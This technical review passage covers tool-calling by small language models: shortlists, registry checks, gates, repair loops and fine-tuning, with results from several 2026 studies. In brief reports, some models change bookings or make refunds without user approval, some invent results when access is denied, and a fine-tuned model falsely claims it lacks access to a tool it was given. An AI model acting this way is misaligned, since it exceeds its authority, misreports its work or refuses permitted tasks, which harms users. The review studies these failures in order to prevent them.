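| Llama 3.1, 8B | 6.0% | 92.0% | 86 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 40.0% | 87.0% | 47 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 79.0% | 91.0% | 12 |

The full list of tools took up about 60,000 tokens and the shortlist about 1,400. With the full list, the small Llama models usually made no valid call at all, while Qwen's calls often went to the wrong tool. With the shortlist, the 8-billion-parameter Llama did as well as the 70-billion-parameter one. The shortlist improved the choice of tool much more than the arguments. Every request needed a tool, so the test doesn't show whether a shortlist changes how often models make unnecessary calls.

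A developer who sees a collapse like Llama's should also check that the server is passing on the whole prompt. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026) had to discard their first results for small models because the server had silently cut about two-thirds of each prompt. In those results, 79% of Gemma 4's output was malformed. The problem disappeared when they raised the server's limit on prompt length.

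A shortlist can also make a call fail, because the model can't choose a tool that the search left out. In an example from *Enrich-Retrieve-Rank* (2026), a user wants to analyse the emotions of a Russian telecom company's phone customers. The right tool is a Russian speech-emotion model, but its name shares no words with the request, so a keyword search misses it. Caldeira's test was easier for keyword searches because the leaderboard's tool names often resemble the requests. They may do worse on a company's own tools, which can have names like `case_update_v3`.

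In a longer task, the search has to run again before each step. *Dynamic Tool Dependency Retrieval for Lightweight Function Calling* (2025) found that searches worked much better when they used the request and all the tools chosen so far, rather than only the latest tool.

### Checking calls against a fixed registry

A registry is the harness's complete list of tools, with the arguments each one accepts. In *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026), the harness runs a call only if the tool is in the registry and the arguments fit its schema. A cautious fallback parser applies the same check, but only to the calls it recovers.

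Checking the tool's name is easy to overlook. A program that only compares arguments with a tool's schema may let an invented tool through, because an invented tool has no schema. Correcting misspelled names is also risky. In Iyer's benchmark, a program that accepted any name within one character of a real one let through a third of the invented tools.

Iyer gave ten models prompts designed to provoke invalid calls. Each model received 60 prompts through an interface that enforced the tools' schemas and 60 through one that only described the tools and asked for JSON. The models made 322 invalid calls. About half contained a value of the wrong type, and 37 named a tool that didn't exist. All but three of those came through the plain JSON interface.

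The table shows how often the two families tested at two sizes made an invalid call.

| Model | Enforced schema | Plain JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 62% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 37% | 57% |
| Ministral 3, 8B | 30% | 45% |
| Mistral Large 3, 675B | 17% | 55% |

Iyer's conclusion that larger models are no better holds for plain JSON, but with an enforced schema the larger model in each family made about 40% fewer invalid calls. With only 60 prompts per model, the difference between the Mistral models could be due to chance. The prompts were also hostile, so these rates are weak evidence of how the models handle ordinary requests.

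A registry check stops invalid calls from doing harm, but unless the harness does something more, the task still doesn't get the call it needed. The check also can't detect a valid call to the wrong tool. If the weather agent had a second tool, `get_past_weather`, that also took a city and a date, a call to it for tomorrow's weather in Tokyo would pass. When Iyer scripted 400 calls that combined one tool's name with another's arguments, 61 passed the check.

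### A form that code turns into a call

Ordinary code can also write the tool call. The model fills in a short form, and code called a deterministic mapper turns it into a call, always producing the same call from the same form.

The most detailed test of this design is *Less Is More*, an April 2026 study by Krishna Narasimhan, unrelated to the phone-app paper of the same name. It uses Joern, a program that represents source code as a searchable graph. Joern has its own query language, which is rare in models' training data. Narasimhan wrote 20 tasks about two Java projects, with seven on the structure of the code, seven on how data moves through it, and six on both.

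Four models attempted the tasks in three designs:

- **Direct query:** the model writes a query in Joern's language, with a syntax guide and examples in the prompt.
- **Form:** the model fills in a JSON form, and a mapper writes the query.
- **Agent:** the model calls five analysis tools over as many as ten steps, then writes an answer.

One request is to trace how user input reaches the database query in a method called `processOrder`. The model selects a data-flow query on the form, enters the method's parameter as the starting point and a call to `execute` as the end point, and sets the output to the matching code with its line numbers.

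The model still has to use the fact that Java programs often run database queries through a method called `execute`, but it doesn't have to write in Joern's syntax.

Each model attempted each task three times per design, making 60 trials, and could retry after some errors. The table shows the percentage of trials with the right result. The last two columns show how many forms produced a query that ran and how many of those gave the right result.

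| Model | Direct query | Form | Agent | Forms that ran | Right among forms that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 43.3 | 58.3 | 25.0 | 100 | 58 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 30.0 | 55.0 | excluded | 100 | 55 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 31.7 | 35.0 | 15.0 | 65.0 | 54 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 30.0 | 35.0 | 15.0 | 53.3 | 66 |

The form beat the direct query by 15 and 25 percentage points for the large models, but by only 3 and 5 points for the small ones. The gains for the small models are two and three trials out of 60, so they could easily be due to chance.

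The agent did worst, even though on Qwen2.5-72B it used about eight times as many tokens as the form. It solved no task that the form didn't also solve. The small models stopped after about three steps, often before they had enough information. Errors can also accumulate with each extra step. Narasimhan excluded the agent results for Llama 3.3 because 36 of the 60 trials failed for technical reasons, including format mismatches.

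#### Is the schema the bottleneck for small models?

The small models' forms failed in 35% and 47% of trials, mostly because the JSON was broken or didn't fit the schema. When their forms ran, they were correct about as often as the large models' forms. This suggests that the small models understood the requests well enough and mainly had trouble writing valid forms. If so, constrained decoding, which Narasimhan proposes as a next step, could bring them close to the large models.

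But the same pattern could appear if small models wrote valid forms mainly for the easier tasks. The 54% for Qwen2.5-7B would then be a score on mostly easier tasks, while the 58% for Qwen2.5-72B covers all tasks.

The published counts show how misleading the comparison could be. The 7-billion-parameter model's 39 working forms equal three trials on each of 13 tasks. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 13 tasks at least once, with 35 right results. If these were the same 13 tasks, the larger model scored 90% on them and the smaller one 54%. This is the most extreme case, but the averages don't rule it out. Narasimhan has released the output of every trial, so anyone could compare the models on the tasks where both wrote a working form.

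Constrained decoding might leave Qwen2.5-7B at 35% or raise it to around 54%, depending on how well the model understands the tasks it currently fails.

The form also had an advantage in the benchmark because Narasimhan wrote a mapper that covers all 20 tasks, whereas real users will make requests that don't fit the form. Even within the benchmark, the form helped most where it had fields for exactly what the task required. For Qwen2.5-72B, it raised accuracy from 33% to 71% on tasks about data movement but made no difference on the combined tasks.

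### Multiple-choice questions in place of a form

In *System 1 agents* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2026), the model doesn't write any of the tool call. Instead, code gives the model a series of multiple-choice questions and reads the probability it assigns to each option. For the Tokyo request, the first question would list every tool, plus "none of these". The code would then search the request and the schema for possible values. For the `city` argument, it might offer "Tokyo" and "not specified". It would then assemble the call from the chosen options, or ask the user for any missing required value.

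The model writes no text, so it can't produce malformed JSON or invent a value. The researchers tested the method on 157 biomedical tools with 1,952 requests, including 307 that no tool could handle. Four of the agents they compared were based on the same 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-4B.

| Agent | Requests fully correct | Calls with an invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, reasoning off | 80.1% | 17–24% |
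| Ordinary, reasoning on | 83.4% | 17–18% |
| Multiple choice, decider-4b | 81.4% | 0% |
| Multiple choice, pplx-decider-flash | 89.8% | 0% |

The last two rows show results for versions of Qwen3.5-4B built to answer such questions. One was clearly more accurate than the ordinary agents and the other was not, so the format doesn't guarantee better accuracy. The design does prevent invented values.

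The multiple-choice agents made no call for only 1.0–3.3% of the requests that needed a tool and included all the required values. On the same requests, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B made no call for 36.5% and Gemma 4 E4B for 24.3% when run as ordinary agents with reasoning on. Both models have 8 billion parameters. But Qwen3.5-4B chose the right tool for at least 93% of these requests as an ordinary agent, so there were few skipped calls to prevent with that model.

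Another 174 requests left out a required value. Qwen3.5-4B made up the value in 97 cases with reasoning off and 28 with reasoning on, while the multiple-choice agents never did. The researchers report that ordinary agents handled at most 5.7% of these requests correctly. That figure is too low, because they marked an agent wrong if it asked the user for the value instead of making a call.

Multiple choice works only if code can find the right value to offer. It can supply a city or a file name but not the text of an email. On tools for searching clinical trials, the multiple-choice agents filled in 83% of values correctly on average, compared with 88% for ordinary agents with reasoning off and 95% with reasoning on.

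### A different model for each step

When code divides the work into fixed steps, each step can use a different model. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on five steps of a home-automation system. Two steps sort requests into types, one turns a command into calls to devices, one plans an automation, and one writes the code for it. The table shows the percentage of cases that five of the models got right.

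| Model | Sort requests | Sort home commands | Call devices | Plan | Write code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 2B | 61.1 | 78.6 | 62.1 | 30.0 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3.5, 4B | 91.7 | 92.9 | 50.9 | 52.0 | 38.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, 8B | 91.7 | 96.4 | 81.9 | 50.0 | 80.0 |
| Gemma 4, 12B | 86.1 | 89.3 | 95.7 | 76.0 | 84.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94.4 | 92.9 | 99.1 | 84.0 | 100.0 |

Two of the small models sorted requests about as well as Claude but were much worse at planning. On device calls, Qwen3.5-4B and the 2-billion-parameter version had opposite faults, which can't be seen in the average score. Qwen3.5-4B made no call for 56 of the 77 commands it should have carried out, although it got 20 of the other 21 right. The 2-billion-parameter version acted on two-thirds of the commands for devices the building didn't have.

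A registry check would have prevented few of these unwanted actions, because 53 of the 70 calls that all the models made in response to impossible commands named a real device, but not the one the user asked for.

The researchers then used local models for sorting and device calls, and Claude Sonnet 5 for planning and code. This combination scored 93.9%, compared with 95.4% for Claude alone, and reduced the cost of the test from $12.13 to $2.15. The 93.9% may be slightly too high, because they had picked the best local model for each step using the same cases.

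They also tried the system in a real building, with one person judging the results. Excluding three cases that hit faults outside the models, the mixed system and the all-Claude system each succeeded in 39 of 43 cases, and the mixed system cost 28% as much as the all-Claude one. With only local models, the system succeeded in 35.

### Making sure that a required call happens

If a type of request always needs the same tool, code can call that tool instead of leaving the decision to the model. A weather app could fetch the forecast as soon as it has a city and a date, then have the model put the result into words. The model can't skip this call, although it can still ignore the result.

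The drawback is that code will also call the tool when the request doesn't need it. Suppose that a share *q* of *N* requests need the tool, and the model skips a share *s* of the calls it needs. Always calling the tool has two effects:

- unnecessary calls added = N × (1 − q), at most
- skipped calls prevented = N × q × s

In ToolFailBench, 75% of tasks need a tool, and Qwen2.5-7B skips 28.5% of the necessary calls. Over 1,000 such requests, always calling the tool would prevent about 214 skipped calls and add at most 250 unnecessary ones. That is a good trade for a free weather lookup but not for a tool that charges a customer's card.

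A gate is a less wasteful option when the model usually makes the call by itself. It withholds the model's answer until the harness's log shows that the required call succeeded. In the Tokyo example, the gate could be a short function:

```python
def may_answer(log):
    return any(
        call.tool == "get_forecast"
        and call.succeeded
        and call.args == {"city": "Tokyo", "date": "2026-12-06"}
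        for call in log
    )
```

When the model sends a reply without a call, the harness runs this function. If the result is true, the user gets the answer. If it is false, the harness can return the unfinished step to the model, as in *Think Before You Act* (2026), or make the call itself. The harness also needs a limit on the number of rounds, or it will loop forever when a model never makes the call. In *StateAct* (2026), an agent that operates a computer gets up to three rounds of correction. Microsoft's *agent hooks* documentation describes a similar check that runs before a response reaches the user.

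The function checks the arguments so that a forecast for the wrong city doesn't open the gate. It must also use the harness's log, because models sometimes cite tools that never ran. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software issues a signed receipt for every call, so a claimed call without a receipt is easy to detect.

The clearest measurements come from a gate placed before an action rather than an answer. Lim and colleagues tested agents that handle bank customers' requests, using a gate that blocked every call that would change an account until the agent had successfully called a tool that records an identity check. The same kind of gate would have blocked the travel cancellations that Claude and GPT models made without verifying the user.

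| Design, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Tasks with a change before the identity check | Tasks completed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 4.3% | 46.2% | $0.009 |
| Code that tracks the stage of the conversation | 4.4% | 20.0% | $0.016 |
| Gate on each call | 0% | 49.0% | $0.022 |

With the gate, none of the 467 attempts to change an account went through before the check. The rule guarantees that result, so the more informative finding is that the agent completed about as many tasks as before. The cost more than doubled, partly because conversations became longer.

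The second design in the table also used fixed rules, but its code had to infer the conversation's stage and offered only the tools for that stage. A wrong inference could hide a tool the agent needed or allow a change too early. The gate needed no such inference because the log recorded whether the check had happened.

A gate can't help a model that never reaches the protected step. Lim and colleagues also ran three models with 8.5 to 11.9 billion parameters on these tasks without a gate. Each completed fewer than 7% of the tasks and attempted about one change for every two tasks, while stronger models attempted three to five per task. In one task, Gemma 4 looked up the same customer by name 27 times. Granite 4.1 gave a reply with neither text nor a tool call in 49% of tasks. Code would have to make the call for these models, or their job would have to be much narrower.

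Some rules help much more than others. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested four gates, and one, which checks whether a booking is eligible for cancellation, accounted for most of the improvement in completed tasks. If a gate crashes, the paper's harness lets the call through. This avoids blocking valid calls by mistake, but a bank would probably want a crashed identity check to block the call.

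### When the right tool is not known in advance

Fixed rules work for the bank because its policy requires an identity check before any change, whatever the customer says. In many other cases, the need for a tool depends on what the request means. A rule that fetches a forecast whenever a message contains "weather" would miss "Do I need an umbrella tomorrow?" and would fetch one needlessly for "Why does weather move from west to east?" The developer can add more keywords or have a model classify the request, but if the classifier misses the umbrella question, the system still skips the call.

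Some systems therefore use code for whatever can be determined from the records and a model for the rest. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) uses code to check which calls happened and in what order, and sends claims that need interpretation to a separate model. In *Think Before You Act*, a model called Kev answers yes-or-no questions about each proposed change, such as whether the user asked for it. An answer counts as "no" only if Kev gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less, so this check blocks few valid actions but lets doubtful ones through.

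Code also works poorly when the next step depends on data the developer hasn't seen. Suppose a program looks up where the user's sister lives and finds the note "Osaka since October, keeps the flat in Kyoto". The developer could not have written a rule for every such note. In *Should SLMs Be in the Driver's Seat?*, Radovič, Canini and Pejović (2026) have a large model write the program. The program makes all the tool calls, and at these points it sends a small model a single question about the data, such as which city to use.

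They tested this on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters solved no tasks when they ran the whole agent step by step. The table shows how small models of three sizes did in the narrower role, with Qwen3.6-27B writing the program.

| Small model that answers the program's questions | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 45.8% |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8B | 52.4% |
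| Qwen3.5, 2B | 61.3% |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 60.7% |

The 2-billion-parameter model was as useful as the 9-billion-parameter one, which suggests that the smaller model could easily handle the questions. A little of the gain may have come from the longer instructions given to Qwen3.6-27B, because Radovič and colleagues saw small improvements even on tasks where the program asked no questions.

The program's weakness was still that a model had to write it before seeing the data. When the small model reported that the data didn't contain an answer, Qwen3.6-27B and the other program-writing models wrote another program, but it hit the same kind of error 55.6% of the time. Qwen3.6-27B solved 81.0% of the tasks when it instead chose each call after reading the previous result.

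## Does returning an error message help a small model correct its call?

An error message can help, but it often isn't enough on its own. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B solved 8 of 50 text games when the harness returned only an error, and 29 when it also listed the valid commands. Showing a model with fewer than 2 billion parameters its failed call and the error can make it more likely to repeat the call.

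### The repair loop

The usual repair loop has four steps:

1. The harness checks the model's call, as a fallback parser does, and runs it if it passes.
2. If the check or the tool reports an error, the harness adds the failed call and an error message to the conversation.
3. The model tries again.
4. The loop ends when a call succeeds or the model has used a set number of attempts.

If the model requests the Tokyo forecast with "tomorrow" as the date, for example, the harness could reply that the date must have the form YYYY-MM-DD. *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (2026) describes a similar loop with a limit of three attempts. In one case, a model operating a computer put both coordinates of a mouse click in the `x` field and left out `y`. After an error message, it wrote a valid click and later completed the task.

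There are three basic ways to retry:

- **Plain retry:** the harness runs the same call again without consulting the model. This can get past a dropped connection but can't fix a badly written date. It can also charge a card twice if the first payment went through before the connection dropped.
- **Retry with the error:** the model sees its failed call and the error message, as in the loop above.
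- **Fresh start:** the harness deletes the failed call and its error, then asks the model again.

Several agent frameworks include retry code, but *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) reports finding no controlled test of it.

### Why very small models repeat a failed call

In *Feedback That Backfires* (August 2026), Gumaan measured how a recorded failure affects six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The main test used a simulated office with 12 tools for jobs such as finding contacts and creating calendar events. Gumaan added typical mistakes to correct calls, such as writing `find_contacts` for `find_contact`. Every model was scored on calls built this way, so larger models didn't face harder mistakes.

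The test compares how likely the model is to write the wrong call before and after the harness records it as a failure:

gain = log p(wrong call | conversation before the attempt) − log p(wrong call | conversation with the failed call and its error)

A positive gain means the record makes a model less likely to repeat the wrong call. The gain was negative for all six models and averaged about −1.03 per token, so the record made each token of the wrong call about 2.8 times as likely on average (e^1.03).

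The table shows two simpler measures. The middle columns give the failed call's share of the combined probability of that call, the correct call and two other wrong calls. The last column shows how often the model's most probable reply was an exact copy of the failed call. Before the failure, that figure was zero for every model.

| Model | Parameters | Share before failure | Share after failure | Exact copy after failure |
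|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 135 million | 14% | 88% | 43% |
| SmolLM2 | 360 million | 12% | 75% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 1% | 60% | 3% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 1% | 30% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.2 billion | 1% | 25% | 0% |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7 billion | 5% | 48% | 27% |

The failed call became more likely in every model, but only the SmolLM2 models often copied it exactly. The larger SmolLM2 models did so less often than the smaller ones.

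Gumaan attributes the effect mainly to copying. When the harness recorded the same call with a neutral reply, "Call recorded", the model still became much more likely to repeat it. The call's presence in the conversation accounted for 83% of the total effect.

Neither a longer error message with a hint about the correction nor an instruction not to repeat failed calls measurably reduced repetition. Quoting the failed call in the error message made repetition slightly more likely. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the failed call's effect on repetition. A bare note that an attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from removing the call's text.

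### The free-running test

Gumaan then tested only Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 24 tasks with up to six steps each. The model always chose the most probable token. A run counted as a loop if the model repeated an action and used all six steps.

| What the harness did with a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that copied an earlier failure | Runs that ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and its error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
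| Kept both and told the model not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replaced the call with a description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Deleted the call and its error (fresh start) | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Kept both but blocked the call's exact text | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Used a description and blocked the exact text | 33% | 7% | 4% |

During decoding, if the model has repeated all of a failed call except its last token, the software blocks that token. Blocking the first token would also rule out the corrected call, which usually starts the same way.

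Blocking reduced repetition, and descriptions probably did too, but neither helped the model solve more tasks. In one task, the model kept sending the same invalid value to `write_file`. With blocking on, it added pieces of the error message as an extra argument, so the calls were no longer identical, but it still sent the invalid value. Another 18% of the model's actions were prose where the harness expected a call, and changing how the harness records failures can't fix those.

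The instruction not to repeat calls was the only change that raised the number of solved tasks, from 10 to 14. It may have helped for a reason other than reducing repetition, since the drop in repeated calls was small enough to be chance. The instruction is easy to try, but this result comes from one model and 24 tasks.

A fresh start caused the most repetition because a model that always picks the most probable token gives the same reply to the same conversation. If the second of six steps fails, the model makes that call five times, and four of the five are copies, a repeat rate of 80%. Choosing tokens partly at random would allow some variation.

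Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, recommends the opposite approach: always clear the failed attempt. Yang assumes that the first attempt succeeds with probability p₀ and later ones with a lower probability p₁, because the failed attempt interferes with them:

chance of success within K attempts = 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1)

One coding agent solved 76.1% of its tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If each later attempt had been as likely to succeed as the first, it would have solved 98.6%. Yang calculates that the later attempts succeeded only 11.3% of the time and attributes the drop to the failed attempts left in the conversation.

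But the tasks left after a first attempt also tend to be the hardest. In Yang's data, an agent that started afresh each time solved 33.2% of tasks on its first attempt but only 49.5% within five. If every task had the same chance of being solved on each attempt, the expected figure within five would be 86.7%. A low success rate on retries is therefore weak evidence that clearing the conversation would help.

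### When the test causes the failure

In the first version of this free-running test, the parser rejected the copied "you:" labels mentioned earlier, so the harness recorded a formatting habit caused by its own prompt as a failure to use tools. The corrected prompt shows only a call, `list_files(folder='notes')`.

Woo and colleagues had a similar problem while testing software that adds guidance to error messages. Some of their folder names contained Korean characters, and Qwen3-32B's calls broke off at the first Korean character. This happened in 12 of 18 runs with the guidance on and 3 of 18 with it off, so the guidance appeared harmful. The difference disappeared when they renamed the folders.

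### Larger models may give up instead

Woo and colleagues found that recording a failed call made models with 3 to 70 billion parameters less likely to repeat it on average, but more likely to repeat it in about 12% of cases. They used different tasks from Gumaan, so comparing the two studies can't establish the model size at which the effect reverses.

Many of these models also didn't try again when they should have. The researchers gave eight models 60 conversations in which a call had failed and the error message named the value to change. In some versions, they added guidance to "call the tool again with the corrected value". The table shows how often each model did so.

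| Model | Error only | Error and guidance | Failed call replaced by a note with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 48% | 87% | 100% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 98% | 93% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 13% | 87% | 100% |
| Gemma 4, 12B | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| Qwen3, 32B | 23% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6, 35B-A3B | 38% | 100% | 98% |

One sentence of guidance made a large difference for every model except Llama, which already retried almost every time. But Llama also kept retrying when the error could not be fixed, such as when the tool denied access.

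Replacing the failed call with a note can make that weakness worse. After unfixable errors, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped 95% of the time with the ordinary error but only 2% with the note. When the researchers kept the failed call and put the same note in a new user message after it, Llama-3.3-70B always stopped and Llama-3.1-8B stopped 98% of the time. For Qwen2.5-7B, keeping the call was slightly worse than replacing it, so no single arrangement was best for every model.

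The harness has to choose guidance that fits each error. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of failing tools, the researchers' software chose the right guidance for only 30% of errors. The software still raised the success rate of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by 14 percentage points when a tool reported an error. On a second benchmark, with longer tasks, it made no measurable difference.

### What to put in the message

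A list of valid choices may be the most useful addition to an error message. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026), models planned up to four commands in a text game and had four attempts to produce a working plan. The table shows how many of 50 games each model solved.

| Message after a failed plan | Llama 3.1, 8B | Qwen2.5-Coder, 14B |
|---|---|---|
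| Plain error | 8 | 14 |
| Position of the error and the rejected command | 9 | 18 |
| The same, plus valid commands, in prose | 29 | 35 |
| The same, plus valid commands, as labelled fields | 29 | 36 |

With plain errors, Llama solved six games on its first attempt and only two more through retries. In a smaller test with 15 games, raising the limit from four attempts to eight did not increase the number of games solved with plain errors.

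Gumaan's finding that hints made little difference is consistent with this, because Gumaan measured whether a hint made the old call less likely, while Ray and Goyal measured whether the model found a working plan. Their method also gives the model part of the answer. A harness can list tool names or permitted units, but not every possible email.

A small model may repeat a mistake even after receiving a specific error message. *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (Bozoğlan, Gündoğdu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that put three correct values in the wrong fields. The server reported three missing fields, but the model sent the same arrangement four times. The researchers changed the server to accept some unambiguous mistakes of this kind and corrected a misleading error message. Llama-3.1-8B then passed 24 of 30 runs, up from 10. They caution that differences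 in earlier test settings may explain part of the gains across the six models they retested.

Large models depend less on the message when the mistake is visible in their own call. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, tested five OpenAI models on mistakes such as missing fields and wrong units. On average, the models recovered in at least 80% of trials even when the message was just "Operation failed." But wording mattered when the problem lay outside the call. After a rate-limit error, the models recovered in 6% of trials when the message was "Wait before retrying" and in 88% when it named the call to repeat.

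### Repeating a call that worked

Large models can also repeat calls that succeed. *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (armincat, 2026) describes a trial of a data agent at the company Funnel. GLM-5.2, a large open model, ran the same successful database query 113 times in one run and 254 times in another. In one of these cases, the model was trying to get more data from a tool that showed only the first 20 rows.

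The agent's instructions also named database tables that didn't exist, so the poor performance wasn't entirely due to the model. Claude Opus 4.8 handled most of these faults. GLM's replies were more than twice as fast, but it made 66% more tool calls, so its tasks took 14% longer on average.

### Practical limits

The harness can detect equivalent calls by putting each call's arguments in a fixed order and comparing the call with earlier ones, including those that succeeded. If it finds a match, it can return the saved result and explain why repeating the call won't help, for example because the tool shows only 20 rows. It should make exceptions for temporary errors and for tools whose results change, such as one that checks whether a job has finished.

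A cap of three or four attempts is a reasonable starting point, given how little Llama gained from more attempts with plain error messages. The harness also needs a limit on total calls per task, because a check for identical calls misses repeats with trivial changes.

The conversation should change before the model tries again. For models below 2 billion parameters, replacing the failed call with a short description is worth testing. For larger models, a safer default is to keep the call and add a new message with guidance and any valid choices. A fresh start needs new information or some randomness, or the model may write the same call again.

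When the attempts run out, the harness itself should report the failure. In a small test by Woo and colleagues, a coding agent needed data from a service that denied it access. Without guidance, Qwen3-8B wrote a file of invented results in two of six runs, and Qwen3-32B did so in three of six. Neither model invented results when given guidance to stop and tell the user.

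## Can training replace these changes in design?

Training can replace some of these design changes. It can teach a small model to write calls in the right format, choose the right tool and recognise when it needs one. In an October 2026 study, training doubled how often an 8-billion-parameter model chose exactly the right tools, and it then did so more often than a model with 402 billion parameters. But training changes only the model's parameters, so it can't fix a server that blocks tool calls, and developers may have to retrain the model when their tools change.

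### How the two kinds of training work

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects conversations with correct replies and adjusts the model's parameters to make those replies more likely. For the Tokyo request, an example would contain the question, the description of `get_forecast` and a correct call. If every example ends in a call, fine-tuning doesn't train the model to answer directly.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and a program scores them. With a common method called GRPO, the model attempts each request several times, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, use this score:

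score = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × tool name + 0.5 × arguments

A forecast call in the right format with the wrong date would still earn at least 0.5. *From Failure to Mastery* (2026) uses a stricter rule that gives such a call nothing. Both scoring rules also reward the model for not making a call when no call is right.

Laskar and colleagues compared fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning scored higher in 15 of the 18 cases where the training and test questions came from the same dataset. When they came from different datasets, reinforcement learning scored higher in 29 of 54 cases, but its average lead was less than one point.

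The choice of training data mattered about as much as the method. Fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B on the Glaive dataset cut its accuracy on another, xLAM, from 68.1% to 43.5%. The researchers suggest that Glaive's narrow format, with mostly single calls, transfers poorly. Another possible cause is that 73% of Glaive's examples contain no call, whereas every xLAM example requires one.

### Training the format and the decision to call

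Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) provide the clearest comparison between training and a better parser in *Small agents should know what their tools do*. They tested Phi-4-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, on the Berkeley leaderboard. The official parser found no calls because the model mostly wrote prose, often with the call in a block of Python code.

| Phi-4-mini | Score on the leaderboard's expert-written questions |
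|---|---|
| Untrained, official parser | 0% |
| Untrained, forgiving parser | 24.7% |
| Fine-tuned, official parser | 74.5% |

The forgiving parser alone accounted for about a third of the improvement. Most of the rest came from changes in what the model wrote. It attempted a call for 86–97% of the prompts that needed one, up from 60–68%, and it became much better at writing several calls in one reply.

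Training can also make a model skip more calls. Kovalenko and Redchych first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on a mixture of their own examples and public tool-use data. The model then skipped the call on 374 of 400 simple questions that needed one, although it had skipped none before training. In 255 of those replies, it wrote that it had no access to the tool described in its prompt. The researchers traced this to stock refusals in the public data. The model still solved more than 99% of the test tasks that resembled the researchers' own examples, so a developer who tested only on similar tasks would have missed the problem.

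Filtering out the refusals restored the calls but made the models more likely to call a tool when none was suitable. Qwen3-1.7B had correctly made no call on 81.2% of questions with no suitable tool, and this fell to 35.4% after training on the filtered data. For Qwen3-4B the figure fell from 88.8% to 75.0%. The researchers then added 1,500 examples in which the available tools were related to the request but couldn't fulfil it, which raised Qwen3-4B's figure to 89.6%. But when the model used shopping tools that weren't in its training data, the same examples increased the number of purchases, cancellations and refunds it made without the user's approval from 24 to 64 across 547 tasks, compared with seven for the untrained model.

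These results suggest that it is harder to train a model to decide whether to call a tool than to format the call correctly. Sun and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning did not make models consistently more selective about tools. A developer has to include training examples of each choice the model will face, then test the model on tools that were not in the training data.

### Training the choice of tool

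Zhou, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection*, trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to choose from a large collection of tools. The researchers, from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, used a workflow with three stages:

1. **Plan:** the model divides the request into steps, each describing one thing a tool must do.
2. **Retrieve:** a keyword search makes a shortlist of up to 15 tools for each step.
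3. **Select:** the model chooses one tool from each shortlist.

The output is a set of tool names and the harness doesn't run any tools, so the study can't show whether training reduces skipped calls or improves arguments. The workflow also excludes tasks in which one step needs another's result, such as finding the sister's city and then getting its forecast.

The training data came from ToolBench, a public collection of requests and web services. Llama-4-Maverick, the 402-billion-parameter model, first removed tools that a request didn't clearly need, then wrote the steps and a short explanation for each decision. The researchers fine-tuned the Qwen models on about 58,000 of the resulting examples, then gave them 300 steps of reinforcement learning.

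In the reinforcement learning stage, a selection scored 1 if it was exactly right and 0 otherwise. The score for a plan combined two measures:

- precision = steps whose search finds a new correct tool ÷ all steps
- recall = the sum of 1/rank for the correct tools found ÷ number of correct tools
- plan score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a request needs two tools and the model writes three steps. The search for one step ranks a correct tool first, the search for another ranks the other correct tool second, and the third step is unnecessary. Precision is 2/3, recall is (1 + 1/2) ÷ 2 = 0.75, and the plan scores about 0.71. The model can raise its score by dropping the extra step or by describing the second tool more clearly.

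The main test had 2,124 new requests and the same 1,419 tools as the training data. A model succeeded only if it chose every correct tool and no others.

| Model | Workflow | Training | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Maverick | Plan and select | None | 10.1% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Repeated searches, no separate plan | None | 30.6% |
| Qwen3, 8B | Plan and select | None | 20.5% |
| Qwen3, 8B | Plan and select | Fine-tuning only | 36.2% |
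| Qwen3, 8B | Plan and select | Reinforcement learning only | 35.7% |
| Qwen3, 8B | Plan and select | Both | 41.5% |
| Qwen3, 4B | Plan and select | Both | 40.3% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | Plan and select | Both | 37.6% |

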